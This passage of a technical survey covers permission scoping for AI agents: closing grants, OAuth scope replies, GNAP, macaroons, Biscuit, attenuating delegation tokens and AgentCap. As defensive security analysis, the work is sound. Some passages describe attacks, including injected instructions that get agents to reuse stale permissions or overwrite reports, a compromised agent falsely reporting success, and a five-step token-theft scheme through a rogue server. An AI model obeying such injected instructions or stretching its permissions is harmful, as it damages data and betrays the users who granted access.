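Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of closing grants by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same points but never closed them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reuse a permission after its subgoal had ended. The version without closure allowed this every time, and PORTICO never did. In six further cases, a live model received a malicious instruction to reuse an old permission to write a file, alter a git repository or send data over the network. PORTICO blocked all six, and the other version blocked none. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they are expected because PORTICO invalidates old handles.

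PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model setup on real code projects, while the version without closure completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that closed permissions too early or gave no way to reopen them, and to models that didn't ask again. In a separate run of 14 tasks with a single model, closure didn't reduce completions, so its effect depends heavily on the contract and the model.

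When agents started with narrow permissions, letting them request more during a task recovered most of the lost completions. On 37 smaller tasks, each repeated five times, agents limited to their initial permissions completed 21%, agents that could request more through PORTICO completed 87%, and agents with a fixed, broader list completed 97%.

A contract for the shared folder could end the agent's delete permission once the last original file was gone, whether that took 75 minutes or 90. The monitor would have to check this itself, for instance by counting the files left in the folder.

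Tallam's Narrow operation removes permissions during a run without stopping the agent. A policy engine subtracts some permissions from the agent's current set, and later checks use the smaller set. The engine might do this when a tool's default permissions are broader than the current step requires. It might also prevent an agent that has read a confidential document from sending data outside the company, even if either action alone would be allowed. In the shared-folder example, an agent that had opened a confidential report might lose permission to write to any folder that outsiders can read, so a record of permissions it made at the start would no longer be correct.

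Tallam measured only the policy engine, with simulated agents and enforcement points. The engine computed the correct intersection for all 5,000 random delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on more permissions than the delegator held. Its decisions took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so the calculation is unlikely to slow an agent down. The measurements don't cover the harder problem of making every enforcement point apply the smaller set of permissions before the agent's next action.

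Permissions may also need to grow during a task. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that the user set a ceiling when issuing the grant. When the system proposes permissions to activate, only those within the ceiling become active. The active set can shrink at any time but can grow only when conditions written into the grant hold. Nothing that happens during the session can raise the ceiling, and only a new grant from the user can replace it.

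For example, the owner of /reports could set a ceiling of read, write and delete but activate only read and write at first. Delete would become active once a separate program had compared the copies with the originals. That program has to be outside the agent's control, because otherwise an attacker who controlled the agent could falsely report success and activate delete. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's actions stay within the ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action and never underestimates its effects, and if any delegated permissions also stay under a ceiling.

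The grant also lists the changes after which it remains valid. An agent that adds a tool, switches to another model or moves from testing code to deploying it may no longer match what the user assessed. Any change not on the list suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would fall within the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang compare this problem to the gap between check and use, because the permission stays the same while the agent or its task changes after the user's approval.

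Zhang and Zhang measure a grant's lifetime in actions instead of hours, and when they combine two grants, the smaller number applies. A budget of 2,700 actions would let the agent read, write and delete each of the 900 files once, however slowly it worked. But a thief could use a stolen token at any time while actions remained, which is a reason to add a deadline, and their model allows one. They report no measurements, but propose that a first experiment record how often harmless changes suspend a grant and how often users have to approve the agent again.

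### Choosing a duration

A short grant limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, and it gives the issuer regular chances to reconsider. The table compares four durations for the 75-minute job. In each case, the agent has all three verbs, and each new grant starts as the previous one ends.

| Length of each grant | Files moved under the first grant | Renewals needed | Access left after the job |
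|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 180 | 4 | none |
| 1 hour | 720 | 1 | 45 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 900 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 24 hours | 900 | 0 | 22 hours 45 minutes |

The job can stop at any renewal, because the issuer may be out of service or may need approval from someone who is unavailable. If the issuer approves renewals automatically, an attacker who controls the agent can renew too, so frequent renewals protect less than they seem to. They still help against an attacker who has copied only the access token.

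How much an interruption matters depends on the task. If the agent loses access between two files, a later run can move the remaining reports, but if it loses access between copying a report and deleting the original, that report exists twice. Kubernetes' developers let supposedly short-lived tokens work for a year, largely to avoid interruptions. Santos-Grueiro prefers an unfinished task to a leftover permission, because people can see that a task is unfinished but may not notice the permission. That is reasonable for moving reports or editing code that someone will review, but less convincing for a database migration, where stopping halfway could do more harm than an extra hour of access.

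For the shared folder, 90 minutes is the best of the four durations. The job should take about 75 minutes, so the agent needs no renewal and keeps access for only about 15 minutes after it finishes. But the issuer could choose 90 minutes only if it knew how long the job would take, and the agent requested 24 hours.

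## How the reply tells a program what it was granted

The agent in the shared folder can find out that it lacks delete permission before it copies the first file if the issuer's reply lists the permissions granted and the agent reads the list. An OAuth reply sometimes omits the list, so the agent has to know what the omission means.

### The fields of an OAuth exchange

When a program needs a person's approval, it usually contacts the issuer twice. It first sends the person's browser to the issuer with a request. For the shared folder, the request could contain these fields:

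```
response_type: code
client_id:     report-mover
scope:         reports.read reports.write reports.delete
state:         k7f2
```

The first field selects this type of exchange and the second identifies the agent. The issuer returns the `state` value unchanged, which lets the agent match the answer to its request. The `scope` labels in the example are made up. Hardt defines no field for duration, so the agent has no standard way to ask for 24 hours of access.

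If the owner approves, the issuer sends the browser back with a code that works once and expires within minutes. This first answer has no `scope` field, so the agent knows only that the issuer approved something. The agent then sends the code straight to the issuer, without going through the browser, and receives the token:

```
{
  "access_token": "q8Zt4LwXn2",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
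  "scope": "reports.read reports.write"
}
```

The token lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour, and the label for deleting is missing from `scope`. The agent has to compare the labels it sent with those it received to notice this, because no field lists what the issuer left out or why. The analyst may have lacked the permission, the owner may have declined it, or the issuer may not have recognised the label. An issuer that refuses a whole request can attach a description of the problem for the developer, but a successful reply has no field for one.

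A program can't tell from the token itself what permissions it was granted. Hardt describes tokens as usually opaque to the program that holds them, so the program should treat a token as a meaningless string and pass it on.

### When the reply has no scope field

An issuer must return the `scope` field if the grant differs from the request, but may leave it out if the two are identical. A missing field therefore means the program was granted exactly what it requested. A program can handle both cases in one line of code, by using the list in the reply if there is one and otherwise the list it sent.

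The rule works only if issuers follow it, because an issuer that removes delete permission without reporting the change sends the same reply as one that granted everything.

A program may also leave `scope` out of its request. The issuer must then either apply a default or return an error. If it applies a default and the reply has no `scope` field, the program has no list of what it was granted. It has to look up the default in the issuer's documentation, and Hardt recommends but doesn't require that issuers document it.

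Refreshing a token changes what "as requested" refers to. Suppose the head of department declined delete permission on the consent screen, and the agent later refreshes its token without specifying a scope. The issuer treats this as a request for the permissions the head originally granted, read and write. If the new reply has no `scope` field, the agent still has read and write. An agent that assumed it had everything in its first request would wrongly add delete to its record.

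### Replies that always describe the grant

A newer protocol removes this uncertainty by making the description compulsory. Richer and Imbault's *Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP)* specifies a system that does much the same job as OAuth but isn't compatible with it. A GNAP issuer must return each token with an `access` field that describes the token's rights, even if they match the request exactly.

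The rights a program is granted may differ from those it requested. Under GNAP, several parties can alter a request while the issuer is handling it, so the owner's decision can leave the program with fewer rights than it requested, or with more.

Two of the specification's sample replies break its own rule by including a token with no `access` field. A developer who copied one of them would build an issuer that omits the description. A program that receives such a reply should treat it as faulty. If it applied the OAuth rule instead, it would assume it had everything it asked for.

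GNAP also lets a program request several tokens at once and name each one. The shared-folder agent could ask for one token named `copy`, with read and write, and another named `remove`, with delete. If the issuer refuses the second, the list it returns contains only `copy`. A missing token therefore means that the issuer refused it, unlike a missing `scope` field in OAuth, which means that the issuer granted everything the program requested. A developer who moves a program from one protocol to the other has to change how it interprets what is missing from the reply.

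The `access` field can hold plain labels or structured objects. For the shared folder, an object might look like this:

```
"access": [
  {
    "type": "shared-folder",
    "actions": ["read", "write"],
    "identifier": "/reports"
  }
]
```

An agent that reads this can see which verbs it has and where they apply, without looking up what a label covers.

OAuth can carry similar objects if the issuer supports Rich Authorization Requests, an extension by Lodderstedt and colleagues. The program puts the objects in a field called `authorization_details`, and the issuer returns them with the token, sometimes with information added. In the draft extension *OAuth Authorization Evidence* (2026), for example, the program sends a mostly empty object. The issuer shows the operation to the user, fills the object with a signed record of what the user confirmed, and includes it in the reply.

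Issuers can add information to the object they return, so it may differ from the requested one even when the program received every permission it requested. A test for equality would then report a problem that doesn't exist, so the program has to compare the actions and resources inside the objects.

### Whether programs must check

OAuth's rule about reporting scopes applies only to the issuer, so a program can comply with the standard without ever reading the scope field. The FAPI working group of the OpenID Foundation writes stricter versions of OAuth for uses such as banking. Its basic version already required issuers to return the scopes they had granted, but it didn't require programs to do anything with them. In *Add requirement for clients to verify scope value*, a discussion in the group's issue tracker, a member proposed requiring programs to check them.

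The proposal responded to a possible attack. The first request passes through the user's browser, and in the basic version it isn't signed, so malicious software in the browser could change the scope. In the shared-folder example, an agent might request only `reports.read`, and the software might add `reports.delete`. If the owner approved the altered request, the agent would receive a token that could delete reports. But the issuer sends the token directly to the agent, so the browser can't alter that reply, and an agent that checked it would find a label it had never requested.

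This defence works only if the issuer always returns the scope. Under the ordinary OAuth rule, the issuer could leave the field out, because the grant matches the altered request it received. The agent would then assume that it had received the scope it originally requested, and would not detect the attack. The more advanced version of FAPI doesn't have this weakness, because it protects requests with signatures.

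The strictest rule would require programs to reject any token whose scopes differ from the ones they requested. The group decided against this because issuers can have good reasons to return different scopes. An issuer might replace a broad scope, `accounts.all`, with the narrower `accounts.read` and `accounts.write`. A customer's accounts might be on several servers that use different names for the same permission. An issuer might also return fewer scopes because the user chose to grant only some of them.

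The group settled on wording, described in the discussion as "fairly vague", that requires a program to check that the scope is what it expects. Members also discussed adding stricter cases to the group's conformance tests, in which a program would have to detect an unexpected scope.

Some vagueness was probably unavoidable, because a label's text doesn't show what the label includes. A developer writing a program for one bank can look up that bank's labels and list the acceptable ones, but an agent connecting to an unfamiliar service has no such list, so "what it expects" gives it little guidance.

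Checking the reply also doesn't show why a permission is missing. Malicious software could remove `reports.delete` from a request as easily as add it, and the reply would then look the same as if the owner had declined the permission.

### Which resource the token is for

A complete list of scopes may still not identify the server where they apply. Suppose the finance and personnel departments each have a file server, and both servers rely on the same issuer and use the label `files.read`. An existing extension, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, lets a program name the server in a `resource` field of its request. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) points out that the extension doesn't define a matching field in the reply, so the program can't tell whether the issuer honoured its choice or ignored it.

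The draft describes how an attacker could exploit this when programs discover servers as they run. Applied to an agent that finds a new file server during a task, the attack has five steps:

1. The attacker sets up a server and publishes a description of it that names a legitimate issuer, one the agent already uses.
2. The agent reads the description and asks that issuer for `files.read`, with the attacker's server in the `resource` field.
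3. The issuer doesn't support the `resource` field and ignores it. The user trusts the issuer and approves the request, and the issuer creates a token based on the scope alone.
4. The agent presents the token to the attacker's server.
5. The attacker copies the token and uses it on the finance server, which accepts tokens with that scope from the same issuer.

The user may not be able to prevent this, since consent screens don't always display the resource prominently. Reading the token may not help either. Some tokens have a readable field for their intended audience, but an issuer can fill it with the name of a whole company or a group of services. The program can't reliably tell from such a name whether the token is meant for the server it is about to contact.

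McGuinness and Hanson propose that the issuer return a `resource` field with the token. If a program requests one resource, the issuer must either confirm it or return an error instead of a token. If the program requests several, the issuer may accept only some of them, but must list the ones it accepts. Some scopes imply access to further resources, and the issuer must list those too, so the program can tell whether it received more or less access than it requested.

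The new field would stop the attack only if programs refused tokens that lacked it, because the issuer in the example doesn't support the `resource` field in requests and so is unlikely to return one. But programs that refused such tokens would also reject those from honest issuers that haven't yet adopted the proposal.

*Resource Indicator Response Parameter for OAuth 2.0*, a parallel draft from March 2026, defines a field with the same name and purpose. McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan (2026) published a newer version of the first draft in October. That version is still a proposal by individuals and will expire in April 2027 unless they renew it.

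### Consent screens with tick boxes

Many programs could once ignore the `scope` field without trouble. If a consent screen offers only "allow" and "deny", a program that receives a token can usually assume that the user approved every permission it requested. Google has gradually replaced such screens with ones that let users choose individual permissions, and a program that receives a token after one of these can assume only that the user approved something.

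Google announced in October 2018 that it would show each permission in a separate dialog, starting that month with new programs and continuing with existing ones in early 2019 (Dawes, 2018, *More granular Google Account permissions with Google OAuth and APIs*). Some older programs kept the old screen much longer. Google's *Consent unbundling in Ads APIs* (2025) reports that the company would begin switching projects created before 2019 in the week of 1 May 2025.

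Google changed Apps Script, its service for automating its office software, in stages. On 8 January 2025, it began letting users grant only some of the permissions requested by scripts they run from the service's editor, so a user could let a script open her spreadsheets but not her forms (Google, 2025). In May, Google (2025) described the same change for add-ons that communicate with Google over the web. It had planned to include published add-ons for its document editors in August, but postponed the start twice, finally to the second week of December (Google, 2025).

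Google next extended the new screen to published web apps and Workspace add-ons built with Apps Script. Google (2025) announced this change in November, and a repost on thenote.app gives the starting date as 7 January 2026. On 20 January, Google (2026) began extending the screen to all Chat apps that use Apps Script. By June 2026, Google listed it as supported for every way of running a script, including in the background.

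Permissions that users had already granted did not change. The new screen appears when a user approves a program for the first time or has to approve it again. For a while, a program can therefore have some users who granted everything and others who granted only part, so its code has to handle both cases.

Google's *How to handle granular permissions* explains when users can choose which permissions to grant. A request for a single permission, such as reading a calendar, has no tick box, and neither does a request for only the user's basic identity. Tick boxes appear when a program asks for two or more permissions besides basic identity, or for basic identity and at least one other permission. A program that asks for a user's email address and access to her files may therefore receive a token for the address alone.

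The guide tells developers to check which scopes the user granted every time, and to switch off any feature whose permission is missing. In its incorrect sample, the program checks only whether it received a token. If it didn't, it treats this as a refusal by the user. Otherwise, it starts using both the calendar and the contacts. The correct sample checks for each scope separately before using the corresponding service.

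Even the correct sample for web servers can lead to a bug when developers adapt it. It looks for each scope with a JavaScript command that also finds partial matches when used on a string. Google's scope for reading and writing spreadsheets ends in `spreadsheets`, and its read-only scope is the same text followed by `.readonly`. A program that used this command to look for the broader scope would find it inside the narrower one and wrongly treat write access as granted. The code in Google's guide to permissions in Chat apps avoids this by splitting the list at its spaces and comparing whole scopes.

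A reply from Google can also list more scopes than the program requested most recently. Google recommends a setting that combines new permissions with those the user approved earlier, so that the program doesn't have to manage several tokens. A program that rejected any token with scopes it hadn't just requested would reject these legitimate tokens too.

Some company accounts skip the tick boxes because administrators can mark a program as trusted or authorise it for everyone in the organisation. Google therefore advises developers to test with a personal account. A developer who tests only with a work account might not see a partial grant until customers start producing them.

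A background script fails at once if it needs a permission that the user didn't grant, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. Google recommends checking for the permission when the user sets up the script. An agent that moves reports overnight is in the same position, so it should read the reply while the analyst is still at her desk.

If users can decline any permission, a program has to handle any combination. Three permissions allow seven non-empty grants, and only the full set lets the shared-folder agent do its job. A grant of read and delete without write would be more dangerous than the one in the example, because an agent that ignored a failed copy could delete the only version of a report.

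Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives developers some control over these combinations. Its *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* explains that developers can mark each scope as required or optional, and that users can deselect only the optional ones. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) reports that Cloudflare made this change mainly because of MCP servers, which give agents access to tools through a shared protocol. Agents that use these servers tend to request every permission they might need for any task, but a user with one task in mind may want to grant only a few.

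For moving reports, the developer could mark read, write and delete as required, so the owner would have to approve all three or decline the job. But this only limits what the owner can deselect. If the issuer removed delete after the consent screen because the analyst lacked that permission, the agent would still receive only read and write, and it could learn this only from the `scope` field.

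## Tokens that a holder can narrow before passing them on

An agent may hold more permissions than its helpers need, even after an issuer has cut down its request. Suppose the agent in the shared-folder example asks a second agent to index the first 300 reports. The helper only needs to read those files, but the agent's token allows reading and writing anywhere in /reports until 10:00. If the agent passed on that token and one report contained a malicious instruction, the helper could follow it and overwrite all 900 reports. A read-only token would prevent the helper from changing any of them.

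In an example from *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a user has $5,000 for a trip to Paris and asks a coordinating agent called Atlas to arrange it. Atlas hands the flights to another agent, with a budget of $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not to pay for them. Once the user has approved the itinerary, Atlas withdraws the first tokens and issues new ones that let each agent spend a stated amount.

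*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes three ways an agent can give a helper less access than it has. The agent can fetch each report itself and forward the contents, but then every read has to go through the agent. It can ask the issuer for a second, narrower token. Or it can make the narrower token itself, without contacting anyone.

An OAuth extension called Token Exchange already lets an agent ask the issuer for a narrower token. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) objects that the issuer must then be reachable every time one agent delegates to another. This is a minor problem for a single helper, but it grows when agents create many helpers in quick succession, work across several companies or have unreliable connections.

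### Macaroons

Birgisson and colleagues designed the macaroon as a token that any holder can narrow. It consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (called caveats) and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short value. Anyone with the key and the message can recompute that value, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the value.

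The service that stores the reports issues the macaroon and also checks it later. It keeps a secret root key, K, and uses the identifier to find that key again. To keep the example short, let the identifier stand for the agent's whole grant. The agent then adds two restrictions for its helper:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "report <= 300")
```

The service computes `s0` and gives it to the agent as the signature of the original macaroon. The agent hashes the first restriction with `s0` as the key to get `s1`, then hashes the second with `s1` as the key to get `s2`. The helper receives the identifier, the two restrictions and `s2`, but not `s0` or `s1`.

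Suppose the helper wants to read report 301 and deletes the second restriction from its copy. The correct signature for what remains is `s1`, which the helper could get from `s2` only by reversing HMAC. It can't delete the first restriction either, because it would need `s0` to compute the correct signature, `HMAC(s0, "report <= 300")`. The helper can add a restriction, because the only key it needs is the signature it already holds. To let a third agent read the same reports until 9:15, the helper would hash `"time < 9:15"` under `s2` and pass on the result.

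When the helper presents its macaroon, the service checks it in four steps:

1. It uses the identifier to find K.
2. It recomputes `s0`, `s1` and `s2` in order, from the identifier and the restrictions it received.
3. It compares the last value with the signature on the macaroon and refuses the request if they differ.
4. It tests every restriction against the request, and refuses if any of them fails.

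Every restriction must hold, so adding one can never widen access. A helper that appended `"operation = read or write"` still could not write, because the earlier restriction to reading would apply.

Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for one HMAC on an ordinary server, compared with 458 for an RSA signature, a common kind of public-key signature. Their Python prototype took about 55 microseconds to add a restriction and about 96 to verify a macaroon. That is fast enough for an agent to make a new macaroon for every subtask and let it expire within seconds. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gives formal security definitions and proofs for the construction.

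A restriction can also require proof from another service. In one of the paper's examples, a discussion forum holds a macaroon for a storage service and wants to let only a user called Bob read one item. The forum creates a new key and encrypts it twice, once for a login service and once under the macaroon's current signature. The login service checks that the user is Bob and uses the key to issue a second macaroon, which might last only minutes. The storage service can recover the key from the first macaroon's chain of signatures, so it can verify the second without having any relationship with the login service or learning Bob's name.

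The main drawback is that only a service with the root key can verify a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also forge one with no restrictions. The storage service therefore can't safely share the key with an outside company that needs to check the helper's permissions.

Macaroons are also usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Madden (2018), in *Non-bearer macaroons*, suggests adding a final restriction that contains a hash of one request and a timestamp, so that someone who stole the macaroon could not use it for a different request.

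### Biscuit

Biscuit is a later token format that any service can verify with the issuer's public key, which can't be used to create tokens. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that the hosting company wanted to authorise requests that pass through a series of internal services, some of which have no concept of a user. With macaroons, every service that checked a token would have needed the token's root key.

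A Biscuit is a list of blocks. The issuer signs the first block with its private key, and the signature covers the block's content and a new public key. The holder has the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder writes a block of restrictions, generates another key pair, and uses the private key it already has to sign the restrictions together with the new public key. It then passes on the longer token with the new private key and destroys the old key. The recipient can add another block in the same way, but removing one would break the chain of signatures. A holder can seal a Biscuit to stop anyone from adding more blocks.

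The restrictions differ from those in macaroons too. Birgisson and colleagues let each service decide what the text of a restriction means, so two services could interpret the same words differently. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a language of facts and logical rules. For the helper, the token might include these two lines:

```
right("/reports/17.pdf", "read");
check if operation("read");
```

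The issuer puts the first line in the opening block to state what the token allows. The agent adds the second line, a check that fails unless the helper is trying to read. The verifying service has to run a logic engine to evaluate these rules. This takes more software than comparing two lists, but the rules can express more complicated policies.

The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, now hosts Biscuit. It says the project includes a specification, a main implementation in Rust and versions for several other languages. The project released version 6.0.0 in June 2025. Macaroons, by contrast, have no formal standard, which Madden (2024) acknowledges in *Macaroons* as a reason not to use them.

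### The Attenuating Authorization Tokens draft

Niyikiza, who works at the company Tenuo, posted a proposal in June 2026 to bring this kind of narrowing to OAuth. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Niyikiza submitted it as an individual, and posting it doesn't mean that the IETF has approved it. Drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, so this one will expire on 17 December 2026 if nobody does.

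The draft describes permissions as a list of tools an agent may call, with limits on each tool's arguments. Suppose the file server has one tool for reading a report and another for writing a copy, and both take the report's number as an argument. The issuer gives the agent the first token below, and the agent makes the second for its helper.

| Field | Agent's token | Helper's token |
|---|---|---|
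| Tools and arguments | `read_report`, numbers 1 to 900; `write_copy`, numbers 1 to 900 | `read_report`, numbers 1 to 300 |
| Expiry | 10:00 | 9:30 |
| Depth | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum depth | 2 | 1 |
| Holder | agent's public key | helper's public key |
| Link to parent | none | hash of the agent's token |
| Signed by | issuer | agent |

The new token may include only tools from its parent, and each limit must be at least as strict as the parent's. It can't expire later than the parent. Its depth, which counts the delegations since the issuer's token, must be one greater than the parent's, and its maximum depth can't be higher than the parent's. The helper's token has reached its maximum depth, so the helper can't delegate further. The rules also allow a child with the same tools, limits and expiry as its parent, which an agent might use to hand a whole job to another program.

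To apply the rules, an enforcement point must determine whether one limit is stricter than another. The draft defines nine basic types of limit, including an exact value, a numerical range and a list of permitted values, and specifies which types can replace which. A range of 1 to 300 can replace 1 to 900, and so can the exact value 17. If an enforcement point doesn't recognise a type of limit, it must refuse the call.

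None of the basic types covers a folder and everything inside it. Comparing the text of paths isn't enough to enforce such a limit, because a path such as `/reports/../budgets` begins with the right folder but leads out of it. The draft outlines a folder limit as a possible extension, in which the enforcement point resolves such paths before comparing them.

Once a token limits any argument of a tool, every call must include the arguments the token names and no others, so a holder can't add limits on other arguments. Suppose `read_report` also takes an optional page number, and the agent wants its helper to read only first pages. The agent's token names only the report number, so it doesn't allow calls that include a page number, and the agent can't add a page limit to the helper's token. An issuer that wants holders to be able to limit pages later has to name that argument from the start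 and allow any value for it. The draft has an "any value" limit for this purpose, though every call must then include a page number.

When the helper calls a tool, it presents the whole chain of tokens. The enforcement point needs the issuer's public key, but doesn't have to contact the issuer. Its main steps are:

1. It verifies the issuer's signature on the first token.
2. It verifies each later token with the public key named in the token before it. The agent's key, for example, verifies the helper's token.
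3. It compares each token with its parent and refuses the call if the child has an additional tool, a looser limit, a later expiry or an incorrect depth.
4. It confirms that each token contains the correct hash of its parent.
5. It tests the requested tool and arguments against the last token in the chain.
6. It verifies a fresh signature on this particular call, made with the key of the last token's holder.

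The hash in step 4 ties a token to one task. An agent might hold two tokens that allow the same tools for different tasks. Without the hash, someone could take a helper's token from the first task and present it as part of the second, which could confuse the audit record or avoid a revocation.

The signature in step 6 covers the tool and its arguments, so nobody can reuse it for a different call. But someone who intercepted it could repeat the same call for about a minute unless the enforcement point records the signatures it has accepted. The draft requires such a record for actions with side effects, such as deleting a file. These checks still don't involve the issuer, but enforcement points that accept the same tokens may need to share the record.

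Niyikiza describes the rule for comparing limits as the new part of the design and reports that formal verification is in progress. An automated search of cases with up to eight limits and eight values found no way to widen a permission. This is useful evidence about the rules, but a product could still implement them incorrectly. According to the draft, an enforcement point that skips the comparison provides no containment.

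Several other drafts from 2026 address the same problem. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, proposes a similar chain of signed tokens and intends the two designs to converge. Its permissions are labels, where `crm.*` includes `crm.read`, and a holder can add a limit that the parent didn't have. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, would instead add a verifiable record of each delegation to ordinary OAuth tokens. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a July draft, has agents obtain narrower credentials from an online server through Token Exchange.

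### AgentCap and call budgets

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use a simpler rule. In their system, a policy engine outside the language model issues a token for one action on one resource, with an expiry and a budget of calls. If the policy allows one type of agent to delegate to another, the child token must satisfy all of these conditions:

```
child action          =  parent action
child resource        =  parent resource
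child call budget     <= parent call budget
child expiry          <= parent expiry
child remaining depth <  parent remaining depth
```

The token's remaining depth is the number of times it can still be delegated. It must fall with every delegation, so no chain can continue indefinitely. Before each call, a gateway checks every token in the chain and refuses the call if any of them has been widened or revoked.

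With a token to read /reports 900 times, the agent could give its helper 300 reads until 9:30, but it couldn't restrict the helper to the first 300 reports, because AgentCap requires the resource to stay the same. Niyikiza's draft lets the agent restrict the helper to those reports, but not limit how many times the helper reads them. The draft's rule is therefore more useful for preventing a helper from reading the wrong files, while AgentCap's is more useful for containing a runaway loop.

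Comparing each child with its parent also doesn't limit what several children can do together. An agent with a budget of 900 calls could give three helpers 900 calls each, for a total of 2,700, and each token would satisfy the five conditions. Preventing this requires a shared running total, or a rule that deducts what an agent gives away from its own budget. Asor acknowledges a related gap, which is that the format doesn't limit how many children one token can have.

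Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, with 949 and 1,054 cases. No attack succeeded with GPT-5.4 as the agent, and across the models they tested, agents completed nearly as many of their original tasks as they did without AgentCap. Each result comes from a single run, with policies that Suresh and Gao wrote for the benchmarks. The main tests measure the whole system, including a check on where sensitive arguments came from, so they provide little evidence about the delegation rule itself. In smaller scripted scenarios, some with several agents, AgentCap blocked every unauthorised action and allowed every legitimate one.

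### Do parent tokens stay dangerous?

On the day Niyikiza posted the draft, Neil Madden (2026) objected on the OAuth mailing list that adding a restriction to a macaroon removes the previous signature, so the recipient can't go back to the broader version. In the new design, the helper has to present the whole chain, so it receives a copy of the agent's token, which is still valid. Madden asked what would stop an agent at the end of a chain from replaying one of the earlier tokens.

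Niyikiza (2026) replied that the parent token stays valid on purpose, because a coordinating agent often needs to create several narrower tokens while it continues to work with its own. A helper that has a copy of the agent's token can't use it without the agent's private key, since each token names its holder's public key and every call needs a signature from the matching private key. Niyikiza accepted that someone who stole the key could use the token until it expired or was revoked, and that the design lacks the protection Madden described. Niyikiza also promised to add the comparison to the draft.

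This answers the objection as long as agents keep their keys separate and every enforcement point checks the signature on the call. In both designs, the delegating agent keeps its original permission, and the helper never receives the secret that protects it, which is the earlier signature for macaroons and the private key for the draft's tokens. The draft gives better protection if someone copies the helper's own token, because a thief could use an ordinary macaroon immediately.

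Language-model agents can easily leak tokens, since tokens may pass through the model's context, tool results and messages between agents. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore recommend keeping private keys in a wallet, a separate program that signs without showing the model the key. Malicious text might still lead an agent to request a harmful signature, but the resulting call could not exceed what its token allowed.

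Offline checking also makes it harder for the agent to cancel a permission it has passed on. Niyikiza leaves revocation to other specifications. Asor adds an optional list of cancelled tokens. Enforcement points can download this list in advance, but they may miss cancellations made since the last download. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer to check online because they think network access is now common enough to make the delay acceptable. Atlas needs some way for cancelled tokens to be detected, since it cancels its helpers' tokens whenever the user changes the itinerary.

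### What the recipient can learn

A helper that receives a macaroon can usually read the restrictions, but they show only what it can't do. The identifier at the start may be a random string that only the issuing service can interpret. The helper can tell from `"operation = read"` and `"report <= 300"` that it can't write or open report 301, but not whether the original grant covers /reports or another folder, or whether it includes permission to read at all. An agent that held only write permission could add the same two restrictions, and the resulting macaroon would allow nothing.

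The absence of a restriction also doesn't show that an operation is allowed. Birgisson and colleagues consider a storage service whose files were originally read-only, so its macaroons didn't need to mention operations. If the service later introduces deletion, those old macaroons contain no restriction against it. They suggest that the service refuse deletion by default and allow it only for macaroons issued after the change. A program that inspected an old macaroon could not tell from it that a deletion would fail.

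Naming an operation in a restriction doesn't grant permission to perform it. The agent in the example has no delete permission, but it could add `"operation = read, write or delete"` to its macaroon. The helper might reasonably conclude that it can delete reports, but the service would refuse the request.

The service can fill some of these gaps if the helper can query it. OAuth supports this through introspection, in which the issuer answers queries about a token. Madden's 2024 slides describe a system whose answers reflect a macaroon's restrictions. For example, the expiry it returns is the earliest of the original expiry and any that a holder has added.

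A Biscuit can be more informative, because its first block can list the rights that later checks narrow. The example in Biscuit's library documentation begins with such a list. A recipient that understands the rules can work out much of what the token allows, but the service may apply additional rules when it receives a request.

A token that follows Niyikiza's draft lists the permitted tools directly. The helper can see from its token that it may call `read_report` with numbers from 1 to 300 and can't call `write_copy`. It can't tell from the token whether the issuer has revoked it, whether a person must approve the call, or whether report 17 still exists.

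This openness also gives the helper information about the agents above it. The draft's tokens are signed but not encrypted, and the helper receives the whole chain. If an agent hires another company's helper to index 300 reports, the helper could see that the folder's numbering runs to 900 and that the agent can write copies of them all.

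## Estimating which permissions an agent's task needs

An issuer can look up what the analyst may do and what company policy allows, but it usually has to infer what the task needs, because the agent receives the task as a sentence or two of ordinary language. If the analyst writes "clear out /reports and keep copies in the archive", the issuer has to work out that the task requires deleting files in /reports but doesn't require access to /budgets.

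The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from a set of approved records. It can process the records itself or send them to a hosted service, and only the second plan requires permission to disclose them. The assistant might not choose a plan until it has seen some results, but the issuer must decide the initial grant before then.

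An issuer that estimates what a task needs can over-scope, by granting a permission the task doesn't need, or under-scope, by withholding one it does. For example, an agent that only has to summarise the reports doesn't need delete permission, but an agent that has to move them does.

### Matching the task to scopes at the issuer

In ordinary OAuth, the issuer receives the list of scopes an agent requests but not the task the agent was given. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) proposes sending the issuer the user's prompt as well. A trusted proxy records the prompt before it reaches the agent and forwards it with the agent's request. The issuer compares each requested scope with the prompt and grants only the scopes that fit.

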